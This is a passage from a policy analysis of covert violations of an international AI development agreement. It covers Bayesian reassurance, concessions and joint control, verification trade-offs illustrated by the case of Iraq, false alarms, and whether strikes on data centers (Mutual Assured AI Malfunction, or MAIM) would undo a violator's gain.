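Patell and Guest write about a leader that has not broken an agreement on AI, but an exposed violator has to persuade a government that has good reason to suspect it. Suppose the injured state had thought there was a 70 percent chance that the violator was restrained, and that an aggressive government would cheat half the time and a restrained one a tenth of the time. By Bayes' rule, discovering the program should reduce the state's estimate of that chance to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.15), or about 32 percent.

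But a state might also cheat because it fears the other side is cheating. If the injured state assumes a restrained but frightened government would cheat 40 percent of the time, its estimate falls only to about 65 percent. Evidence of motive, such as records of the meetings where leaders approved the program, could therefore change that estimate considerably.

The violator's reputation also does less to make a new promise credible. The violator put that reputation at stake when it signed the agreement, and then cheated. It may still have cared about its reputation but expected to escape detection. Once the injured state exposed the cheating, however, the violator lost much of that reputation, so it now has less to lose by lying again.

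Domestic safeguards are also less reassuring. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for how its AI models should behave. It could also give Congress more control over the use of force, but they note that such a law would be difficult to draft. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress about armed conflict covered only combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and a first strike with AI weapons might be over much sooner. The violator's legislature either did not know about the covert program or went along with it, so the injured state has little reason to rely on that legislature as a safeguard.

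Cheating weakens foreclosure guarantees most, because it shows that the violator can hide powerful AI. There is also little time to prepare them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the necessary chip controls could take several years to develop. In the earlier example, an injured state that discovered the program in month 18 would have only three months to decide.

In some ways, an exposed violator may be easier to bind than a leader that has done nothing wrong. Because it faces a threat of attack, it might accept terms that the United States would reject today as a surrender of sovereignty. The type shift problem can also work in its favor. A new government that published the program's records and prosecuted the officials responsible would clearly break with its predecessor, though nobody could guarantee that a later government would keep to the same course.

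### Trading away the advantage itself

The violator's promise matters only if the violator is going to become stronger. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not avoid war by giving up some of its future strength. He proves that in a two-period bargaining model, however large the expected shift in power, war never occurs if the states can also trade the resources that determine their power. After the First World War, for example, the rapid growth of the American navy alarmed Britain. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

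The violator might not need to give up its whole gain. In the earlier model, where each state lost 1 by fighting, a shift of 0.3 led to war however the two bargained, but a peaceful settlement was possible if the shift was below 0.267. The violator could reach one by giving up a little more than a tenth of its expected gain and leaving the injured state nearly all the savings from avoiding war. If it kept those savings for itself, it would have to reduce the shift to 0.067, giving up more than three quarters of the gain.

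#### Chips, methods and models

Chadefaux argues that intangible advantages, such as better training methods, mostly work by making material resources more effective, so a state can offset them by giving up enough of those resources. Suppose each state has 100 units of chips, the violator's methods are four times as efficient, and capability is again computing power times efficiency. If the violator gives the injured state 60 units, the violator's capability is 40 × 4 = 160 and the injured state's is 160 × 1 = 160. The transfer removes the coming shift in power if the violator has no hidden chips.

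But if the injured state later learns the violator's methods, it will have a capability of 640 against the violator's 160. The violator would then be the one that feared the future, so it might refuse the trade. Sharing the methods instead would give each state a capability of 400 without moving any chips.

Sharing a model also removes the shift, but it spreads the AI that the agreement was supposed to prevent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to limit that danger. The leader's model would run on tamper-resistant chips that the other state controlled. That state could use it privately and permanently, but could not change it, pass it on or remove its safeguards.

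This would equalize the two states only until the violator developed something better. To prevent the gap from reopening, Aarne and Petrie consider a rule that a state must share each leading model before using it. They think the rule would be hard to enforce with the chips unless there were a trusted third party.

Scher and Thiergart imagine a milder settlement. An American company develops AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the two governments agree to slow American development, with most of the monitoring on the American side. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic benefits. The slowdown would hold back the power shift, and the older models would narrow it somewhat, but money would only compensate China for the shift that remained.

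#### Joint control

Joint control lets the violator keep its gain but prevents it from using that gain alone. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which AI chips would need a license to operate, and each side could disable much of the other's computing power by withholding licenses. They do not expect states to use the veto often, but it would give the weaker state leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. The veto would not cover chips outside the licensing system.

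Aarne and Petrie also consider moving all leading AI research into a single international project, which would remove the advantage as long as nobody ran another project in secret. The European Coal and Steel Community is a partial precedent. Its founding treaty of 1951 put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and other members under a common High Authority, which could impose fines but had no physical means of enforcing them. Chadefaux sees much of the Community's value in early warning, because France would notice if Germany began to divert steel to rearmament. But the members negotiated the treaty years after Germany's defeat, while the injured state would have to secure joint control within months from a violator that had not lost a war.

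#### Concessions made at once

A cash payment compensates the injured state for worse terms later without changing the balance of power, unless that state can quickly turn the money into military strength. Territory can change the balance directly. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria so much that war between Austria and Russia seemed possible. The partition of Poland in 1772 compensated Austria with land, which restored the balance at Poland's expense.

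The violator could also give up strength outside AI. It might dismantle missile interceptors or withdraw forces from a disputed coast, and inspectors could confirm either step much more easily than the deletion of a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting military capabilities to roughly their current size, which would prevent a state from turning better AI into huge fleets of drones. But they warn that AI might bring military advantages that need no new equipment, such as better strategy or more effective cyberattacks.

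Such trades can still fail. A violator may be unable to give up part of a capability that comes all at once, so it has to offer too little or too much. It may also want the AI for economic growth and refuse to give that up to reassure a rival. Chadefaux finds that when resources provide both wealth and power, a rising state that cares much less about the future than the declining one will not give up enough today to prevent war.

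The two states will also want different guarantees. Aarne and Petrie expect a lagging state to demand that the overall balance of power stay roughly as it is. The leader would prefer to guarantee only that its AI will not threaten the lagging state's sovereignty, especially by undermining that state's nuclear deterrent, so that the leader can keep its other gains. They think the lagging state might press for more while it still has leverage. An injured state loses that leverage once its chance to use force has passed.

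The injured state also has to promise not to attack, because a violator that admits inspectors to its secret sites gives its rival a list of targets. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. He doesn't think they trust each other enough for pledges alone to work, and relies more on making both societies resilient to attack. After the cheating is discovered, the two states could exchange concessions in stages so that neither has to give up everything first.

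### How much reassurance is enough

To reassure its rival, the leader only has to bring the danger below the level at which the rival would rather fight. Some doubt can remain. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, and whether the leader would use it for trampling. The promise also doesn't need to hold forever if the rival expects to catch up. In the month-18 example, the violator would be alone with its new capability for four months, so a deposit might have to restrain it only for that long.

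This should make promises more useful than they first appear, but discovering the cheating raises all the relevant estimates. The numbers in the table are invented, except the chance of hostile intent, which comes from the earlier calculation. Reassurance reduces that chance from 68 to 40 percent, while halting the program makes the violator less likely to gain the advantage.

| Situation | Decisive advantage is possible | Violator gains it | Violator uses it for trampling | Combined chance |
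|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discovery | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |
| After discovery | 60% | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| After discovery, with reassurance | 60% | 90% | 40% | 22% |
| After discovery, with a halt | 60% | 30% | 68% | 12% |
| After discovery, with both | 60% | 30% | 40% | 7% |

Suppose again that destruction would cost the injured state 100. If an attack carries a 30 percent risk of nuclear war, its expected cost is 30.7. By Patell and Guest's rule, the injured state should then attack if the combined chance is above about 31 percent. Discovery alone raises the chance above that level, but reassurance brings it back below. If the risk of nuclear war is only 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 11 percent, and reassurance still leaves the chance at twice the threshold. The halt alone brings it close to the threshold, but the injured state also needs some reassurance before peace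 becomes the better choice.

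## Uncertain evidence and the threat that is meant to deter cheating

So far, this report has assumed that the injured state knows its rival cheated. A real government would more often have only uncertain evidence, such as a smuggling route, an unexplained power line, or a defector who might be lying. The rival may not have cheated at all, so while the government is still unsure, "the monitoring state" and "the suspect" are better names for the two sides.

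Uncertainty also affects whether a rival cheats in the first place. In the earlier model of preventive war, the rival's power simply grows. A covert program grows only if a government decides to start it, and a threat can influence that decision. If the rival knew that the monitoring state would detect any program in time and attack, it would gain nothing by starting one, and the monitoring state would never have to fight a preventive war.

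### A hidden decision to arm

In *Known Unknowns* (*International Organization*, 2014), Debs and Monteiro build a theory of preventive war on this paradox. Earlier theorists had treated large, rapid power shifts as a product of economic growth and considered them sufficient to cause war. Debs and Monteiro reply that most such shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make.

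The model has two players, a deterrer and a target. The target decides in secret whether to invest in arms that would later shift the balance of power. The deterrer then receives a signal that may or may not reveal an investment, and decides whether to attack before the new arms are ready. If it doesn't attack, a target that has armed can present the new balance as a fait accompli and demand better terms.

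A small game with invented numbers illustrates this. The target loses 2 by arming. If the deterrer leaves an arming target alone, the target gains 10 and the deterrer loses 10. If the deterrer attacks, the target loses 5, the deterrer loses 2, and the program always stops. The signal reveals half of all programs and never gives a false alarm.

Suppose the deterrer attacks only when it has proof. A target that arms loses 2, then has an even chance of losing another 5 or gaining 10. On average it gains 0.5, so it arms. To prevent this, the deterrer must sometimes attack without proof. But if it always attacked, the target would have no reason to arm, and the deterrer would be fighting wars against a harmless state.

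The game settles between these extremes. The target arms a third of the time. When the signal shows nothing, the chance that the target is arming anyway is then 20 percent, and an attack that costs 2 has a 20 percent chance of saving 10, so the deterrer is indifferent. It attacks in a fifth of these cases, which is just enough to make the target indifferent too. (No government tosses a coin over a war. The percentages stand for what each side cannot predict about the other.)

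Better detection solves the problem. If the signal revealed 60 percent of programs, arming would leave the target worse off by 1 on average, even if the deterrer attacked only when it had proof. The target would therefore not arm, and there would be no war. With these numbers, the target stops arming once the signal reveals about 53 percent of programs, so detection can be far from perfect.

Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. In the small game, war is more effective if it achieves the same thing with smaller losses for the deterrer.

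| Deterrer's cost of war | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Share of wars against a target that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 27% | 60% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 47% | 14% |

A state that would lose little by going to war will attack a rival on weak suspicion of cheating. The rival knows this and seldom arms, so most of the attacks hit innocent states. A state that would lose a lot by going to war needs stronger evidence before it attacks, and rivals take advantage of this by arming more often.

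The last row is closest to a rivalry between nuclear powers. In that row, cheating would be common and mistaken wars fairly rare. If the deterrer expected to lose more than 10 from a war, it would not attack even with proof, and better monitoring would lead to neither war nor compliance. So transparency brings peace either way, but it prevents cheating only if the threat of force is credible.

The result also bears on the choice between acquiescence and war. A violator that has nearly finished a covert program either doubted its rival's resolve or expected to escape notice. If it expected to escape notice, monitoring was probably poor, and the rival may have to rely on that same monitoring for its grounds to attack. A defector with documents could still supply excellent evidence very late. But even a government with proof that a program exists may not know how far the program has advanced,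 and both how much power has yet to shift and how much time is left to strike depend on that.

### When an agreement can survive without inspectors

An agreement gives the suspect something to lose, which is another reason not to arm. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) work out when this is enough to deter it from arming.

In their model two states again divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. Under an agreement, the suspect refrains from arming and the monitoring state offers it a better share. The suspect can cheat by investing in arms, which may take several periods to succeed. Once it succeeds everyone knows, because the suspect wants to use its new power to bargain. Until then the monitoring state depends on its own intelligence, and if it detects the cheating, the agreement ends. The two states can sustain an agreement without inspections if

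δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a benefit next period counts compared with one today | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of covert work succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects a period of covert work | 0.5 or 0.05 |
| k | What one period of covert work costs the suspect | 0.05 |
| S | What the two states together save by keeping the agreement | 2 |
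| W | What the suspect could expect from a conflict once it had armed | Varies |
| V | What the suspect could expect if the agreement collapsed before it had armed | Varies |

The difference W − V is the temptation to cheat. The right side of the condition is the suspect's expected gain from one period of cheating, minus the cost of the work. S is also the largest reward that the monitoring state can offer for compliance without ending up worse off than with no agreement. The suspect loses this reward if its program succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the program has not yet succeeded but the monitoring state detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

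With δ = 0.95, the benefits of all periods together are worth 20, so an S of 2 means the agreement saves a tenth of everything in dispute. When τ is 0.5, the left side is 0.95 × 0.55 × 2 = 1.045, and the agreement holds if the temptation is no more than about 11.5. Lowering τ to 0.05 reduces the left side to about 0.28 and that limit to about 3.4.

The chance that the program succeeds before anyone detects it is λ/[λ + τ(1 − λ)]. This is 18 percent when τ is 0.5 and 69 percent when τ is 0.05. With the weaker monitoring, a suspect that keeps working in secret will probably finish the capability before its rival detects the program.

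Coe and Vaynman cite the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as agreements that needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could report on them. A government could exceed a ship's tonnage limit slightly without anyone noticing, but the British Admiralty thought small violations mattered little. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because a factory that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to military ones.

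### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

If intelligence alone is too weak, the suspect can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also learn where the suspect's defenses are weak or which buildings to bomb, which would improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack using what it has learned.

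Suppose that without an agreement the monitoring state in the example would attack, and that war would leave it with 12 of the 20 and the suspect with 6. If the suspect armed first, it could expect 16, which is 10 more than it would get from war, so its temptation is 10. To deter it, the monitoring state would have to detect at least 42 percent of covert work per period. Spying detects only 5 percent, so the two states need inspectors. But if the inspectors' discoveries raised the value of an attack from 12 to more than about 13, no division of the benefits could satisfy both sides. The monitoring state would demand at least what it could now win by force, and the suspect would do better to expel the inspectors and arm than to accept those terms.

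Britain faced this trade-off in the early 1930s, when France wanted inspections for any agreement on air and land forces. British stocks of war material had dwindled, and the Admiralty considered this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack. Inspectors would have shown the French how little that promise was worth, and ministers feared this would undermine the alliances that kept the peace.

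The United States and the Soviet Union worked around a similar problem. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime anywhere," then realized it could not accept such access to its own factories. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American experts devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the chance of detection was high enough.

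### Cheating that would be swift and decisive

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, two states could always reach an agreement, even on a weapon that one of them could build quickly and that would decide any war. This is surprising because speed and decisiveness are the usual reasons for thinking AI too dangerous to limit by treaty.

If monitoring is perfect, signing the agreement does not weaken the rival's position. The rival knows at once if the suspect starts to arm, and responds as quickly as it would have without a treaty. Until the suspect cheats, both states save the cost of competing. In the numerical example, perfect monitoring would let the agreement survive a temptation of about 20.5, more than the whole amount in dispute.

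Coe and Vaynman's model treats every costly response as equivalent, whether the monitoring state invades, bombs a few sites, imposes sanctions or arms itself in return, because each aims to preserve that state's relative power. But a state that discovers an AI program too late to match it cannot respond by arming itself, which affects the argument in more than one way.

The claim that signing leaves the monitoring state no worse off is doubtful if the state's capacity declines under the agreement. Suppose it would need ten months to match a rival's program, but could have matched it in four had it never signed. The agreement would then have set it back six months, even if it detected the cheating instantly.

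The threat may also be less credible if force is the only response left. Counter-arming is expensive but fairly safe, so the suspect has reason to believe that its rival would do it. The suspect may doubt, however, that a government would risk nuclear war over a training run. Coe and Vaynman allow for this, since the monitoring state in their model sometimes tolerates the other's arming when there is no agreement. Perfect monitoring would then still support an agreement, as long as competition would be expensive for both sides. But the suspect would comply to avoid that expense and keep its better share of the benefits, not because it feared an attack.

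### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear program from American intelligence before the war. It continued to hide parts of that program, and most of its biological weapons program, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family dispute. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its work on these weapons, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no active weapons program.

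Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory. It fits well, because Iraq was not arming, the United States had no conclusive evidence that it was, and American leaders expected to win at a modest cost. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had proved so good at concealment that they did not expect to find direct evidence.

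Coe and Vaynman try to explain why Iraq did not end the uncertainty by giving inspectors full access. While the inspectors worked, the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs and also protected Saddam.

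In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some of their analysts suggested that Iraq might be worried about the regime's security. Iraq's fear of a coup therefore led it to obstruct inspectors, just as Washington expected a state hiding weapons to do.

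The two pairs of scholars disagree about whether inspections could have prevented the war. Debs and Monteiro think inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no program. Coe and Vaynman think they could have, if there had been enough of them and they had permanent access to every suspicious building. They note that after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, settled the question at a modest cost even during an insurgency. But the group had an occupying army to protect it, and the regime that its inspections might have endangered had already fallen.

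The final months before the invasion are hard to explain with any theory that blames the war on poor information. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In early March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, and the United States invaded about two weeks later. One possible reply is that Washington learned little from a few months of access about what Iraq would do years later, once sanctions had ended. Removing Saddam had also been official American policy since 1998, and not only because of his weapons. It is hard to say how much of the decision to invade came from uncertainty and how much from the wish to remove him.

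### How much an alarm proves

Both models assume clearer evidence than states usually have, because their signals can miss a program but never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not qualitatively change their conclusions. A high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

Suppose the monitoring state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating. Its intelligence raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases when the rival is cheating and in 10 percent of cases when it is not. Among 1,000 such situations, 100 involve cheating and produce 80 alarms, while the other 900 involve honest rivals and produce 90. The rival is therefore cheating in only 80 of the 170 cases that raise an alarm, or about 47 percent.

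| Chance of cheating before any evidence | Alarms when the rival cheats | Alarms when it does not | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 40% | 80% | 10% | 84% | 13% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 57% | 37% |

In the last row, the monitoring state is suspicious and has poor intelligence, so finding nothing lowers its estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating only from 40 to 37 percent. American analysts were in roughly this position over Iraq. On those assumptions, they had some reason to give little weight to the lack of evidence, but their presumption of guilt was the weaker part of their reasoning.

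How strongly a refusal to admit inspectors suggests guilt also depends on how often innocent states would refuse. Suppose that after the alarm in the first row, the monitoring state asks to inspect and the suspect refuses. If 90 percent of guilty states would refuse but only 10 percent of innocent ones, the chance of guilt rises from 47 to 89 percent. If 60 percent of innocent states would also refuse because they feared espionage, it rises only to 57 percent. American officials who took Iraq's obstruction as strong evidence were in effect assuming that an innocent regime would have let the inspectors in.

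Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on how much the monitoring state would lose by responding. Suppose it would lose 10 if the rival's program succeeded and 5 if it attacked to prevent this. It should then attack only if the chance of cheating is above 50 percent. If it could instead match the program and lose only 0.5, it should start once the chance is above 5 percent. At 47 percent, it should therefore match the program rather than attack. It can also stop building if the alarm turns out to be false, but it cannot undo an attack.

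A state that discovers a program too late to match it can therefore no longer use the response that weak evidence would justify. It needs better evidence than before and has less time to find it. A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability that the rival is cheating from 47 to 88 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first's. If two agencies rely on the same defector, their errors are not independent, and their reports count as one alarm.

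If an honest state faces a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 65 percent. A government that attacked on the first alarm would probably attack that state within the decade, even though it had kept the agreement. Frequent false alarms would also weaken deterrence. With the figures in the first row, cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 70 percentage points. If honest states set off alarms half the time, cheating would raise that chance by only 30 points, and the suspect would have less reason to comply.

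### Why AI produces ambiguous evidence

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines why some technologies are much harder to limit than others. Almost all military technology has civilian uses, so the paper asks more specifically how easily an outsider can tell military work from civilian work, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The second question matters because inspectors of a widespread technology will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

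Vaynman and Volpe applied these questions to 24 kinds of weapons technology. Nuclear technology does badly on the first question, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it has few uses and is separate from most other military and economic activity, so governments could accept inspectors without exposing much else. In the worst combination, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control, civilian and military work look alike and the technology is widespread. They put drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology in this group. The Soviet Union and the United States failed three times in the 1970s and 1980s to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it.

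In their chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. The same algorithms can manage a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of attack drones. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need to see a model's code and training data and learn how its owner used it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

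This argument applies most directly to a ban on military AI. A cap on training would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would only need to know how large a training run was, not what it was for. Finding that out would still involve access to computers that do many other things.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. He thinks such runs are reasonable to monitor for now because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. But a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm the size of one run, a monitor might ask for records of how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are running. Those records could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its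 computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

An honest state could look guilty because an outside observer might not be able to tell whether a surprising model came from a secret data center or a clever idea. As training methods improve, a state might stay under the cap and still produce a model that its rival thought impossible without cheating. Models can also gain abilities after training by using more computation on each answer.

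Evidence of cheating is less certain when there are many sites to watch. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centers and five of them are doing forbidden work. If monitors flag 80 percent of the forbidden sites and 1 percent of the lawful ones, they will flag about 14 sites, of which about ten are lawful. Asking to visit all 14 might settle the matter in a few weeks, while attacking them would destroy about ten lawful businesses and miss about one forbidden site.

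Daley thinks better monitoring technology would help less than one might expect, because AI that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless records, including records that a rival has stored for years. The inspected state therefore shares less. The monitoring state becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of espionage. Iraq and the United States went through a similar cycle without AI.

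Politics can keep the cycle going, because no instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither figure followed from seismology. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it can't be verified. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise draws on the history of nuclear verification to warn against worst-case thinking and planning.

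Daley's main remedy is to give monitors only what they need to confirm the size of a run, and to let the inspected state check what they have collected and kept. The missile sensor of 1987 did this for one factory. Researchers have reduced the leakage of secrets in a few narrow AI verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also proposes that the two countries test possible methods together before they negotiate, so that both know the error rates.

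Ambiguity about AI may be more dangerous than AI's power. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. If a state ran a secret program under an agreement, each side would know less about the other than in such a race.

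Daley points out that an agreement which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." The evidence may also be weakening by then. A training run draws power and occupies chips for weeks or months, and a monitor can look for both. Afterwards the chips can return to lawful work, and the weights are easy to hide. A government that first learns of the program at that stage would have to decide whether to use force based partly on evidence that was already disappearing.

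## Whether force would remove the violator's gain

The fifth premise is that an attack would undo or halt the power shift. Whether it would do so depends on what the injured state wants to achieve and how far the covert program has advanced by the time of the attack.

The least ambitious aim of an attack is to delay the violator's AI program. If an attack wrecks a data center in the middle of a training run, the violator loses at least the time it needs to replace the chips. A more ambitious aim is to destroy what the program has already produced, which would require finding every copy of the weights and everything the violator has made with them. The most ambitious aim is to remove the government that runs the program, which usually takes an invasion. Allied troops ended Germany's nuclear program this way in 1945, when they carried off its uranium and interned ten of its scientists in England.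 Nuclear weapons make this aim unachievable against a great power. Even without nuclear weapons in the way, removing the government might not remove the gain, since a new government would inherit the weights.

### Before and after training ends

In the earlier example of a discovery in month 18, the violator needs six more months. The injured state needs ten months to match the program and three to prepare an attack. Suppose the violator has spread its training run over 20 hidden sites of equal size, and the injured state has found 12. It destroys them three months after discovery, when the violator has three months of work left. With only 40 percent of its chips remaining, the violator needs 3/0.4 = 7.5 months to do that work, so it finishes 10.5 months after discovery. By then the injured state has caught up. The attack succeeds despite missing eight sites because it only had to delay the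 violator by four months.

Suppose instead that training took only the first two of the six months, and the violator needs the other four to turn the finished model into usable power. The same attack comes a month too late to stop the training, and the violator has already copied the weights and can run them elsewhere. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* puts the electrical power needed to serve a finished model at about half that of a training facility. If the violator has hidden ten copies and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, and the violator can lower it further by hiding more copies with almost no effort.

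What an attack can still accomplish at that stage depends on the work the violator has left to do.

| Work remaining | What an attack could hit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the training run | Chips and power supply | Delay until the violator replaces them |
| Running many copies of the model, for example to do research | Chips and power supply | Slower progress until the violator replaces them |
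| Building weapons the model has designed | Factories and test sites | Delay, as in any arms program |
| Using software flaws the model has already found | Very little | Almost none |

It can therefore be too late to use force well before the violator can use its gain. If the violator's advantage lies mostly in possessing the weights, the injured state has to be ready to strike before training ends, and in this example it is a month late. If the advantage lies in a fleet of new weapons, the injured state may have years to strike the factories.

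An open attack also ends the violator's need for secrecy. The violator could then move the forbidden work into the data centers it had declared to inspectors, and might go faster than before. The 12 destroyed sites, at 5,000 chips each, would have held 60,000 chips, fewer than one large commercial data center. To preserve the delay, the injured state would have to attack the declared centers too, which would harm the ordinary businesses that depend on them.

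### How long a delay has to last

Suppose the injured state would lose 0.3 in every period from the power shift, starting now, and discounts the future by the same factor of 0.9 as before. Postponing the loss for k periods is then worth 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^k)/0.1 to that state.

| Length of the delay | Value if the attack is certain to work | Value if it has a 60 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.30 | 0.18 |
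| 4 periods | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 8 periods | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Permanent | 3.00 | 1.80 |

If the attack costs the injured state 1, a certain success has to last about four periods to be worthwhile, and an attack with a 60 percent chance of success has to buy about eight. A 3 percent risk of nuclear war, which raised the expected cost of war to about 4 in the earlier example, outweighs even a permanent success. (These figures leave out any fear that the violator would go on to destroy the injured state.)

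A short delay is worth more if the injured state uses it to catch up. But if the two states signed their agreement because they feared the AI it restricted, the injured state would have to use the delay to reach a new agreement, or attack again each time the violator rebuilt.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that force would work comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to win a strategic monopoly, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. The measures they list escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

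In their view, this is already the default situation between the great powers, because leading AI projects are large and easy to hit. No defense can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could still recruit insiders or sabotage the site during construction. A government that bids for dominance should therefore expect others to disable its project before it is finished.

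Hendrycks and colleagues add that states have to maintain the standoff. They say states should tell each other which acts would provoke which responses and build large data centers far from cities. States should also agree not to fortify these data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers.

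MAIM is mainly a theory about an open race, but it also bears directly on agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break a moratorium that has no threat of force behind it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call escalation ladders, transparency and verification the "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce. Under such an agreement, sabotage would remove the violator's gain, as matching the violation does in ordinary arms control. If sabotage would not stop a program discovered late, the agreement would have no remedy left.

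### Seeing the program in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. A written agreement would largely remove this difficulty, because with a cap on training runs both sides would know what counts as a violation. It would help less with the other problem they raise, which is that outsiders may not see a project, or may see it but be unable to tell how dangerous it is.

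Jason Ross Arnold develops this second point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He thinks MAIM relies too much on counting chips and data centers, when a new algorithm or a more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than rival models. Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts and development to spread over many sites. He points out that spying on a rival's project looks much like stealing from it, so monitoring could itself cause a crisis.

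Arnold worries that both kinds of error can lead to disaster. A state that misses a breakthrough may lose its independence, and a state that mistakes a national cloud computing scheme for a bid for dominance may start a war. If each side fears a surprise, each has a reason to strike early and knows that the other does too. An injured state also has to strike early to catch the program before training ends, so force would do the most good when the evidence is weakest.

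Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the most dangerous phase, in which AI systems do AI research without people, to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it. This is a fair defense of MAIM compared with an unregulated race. It is less reassuring for a state that has given up its own program under an agreement, because it starts further behind and is looking for a program that its rival designed to be hidden.

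### Whether the threat would deter

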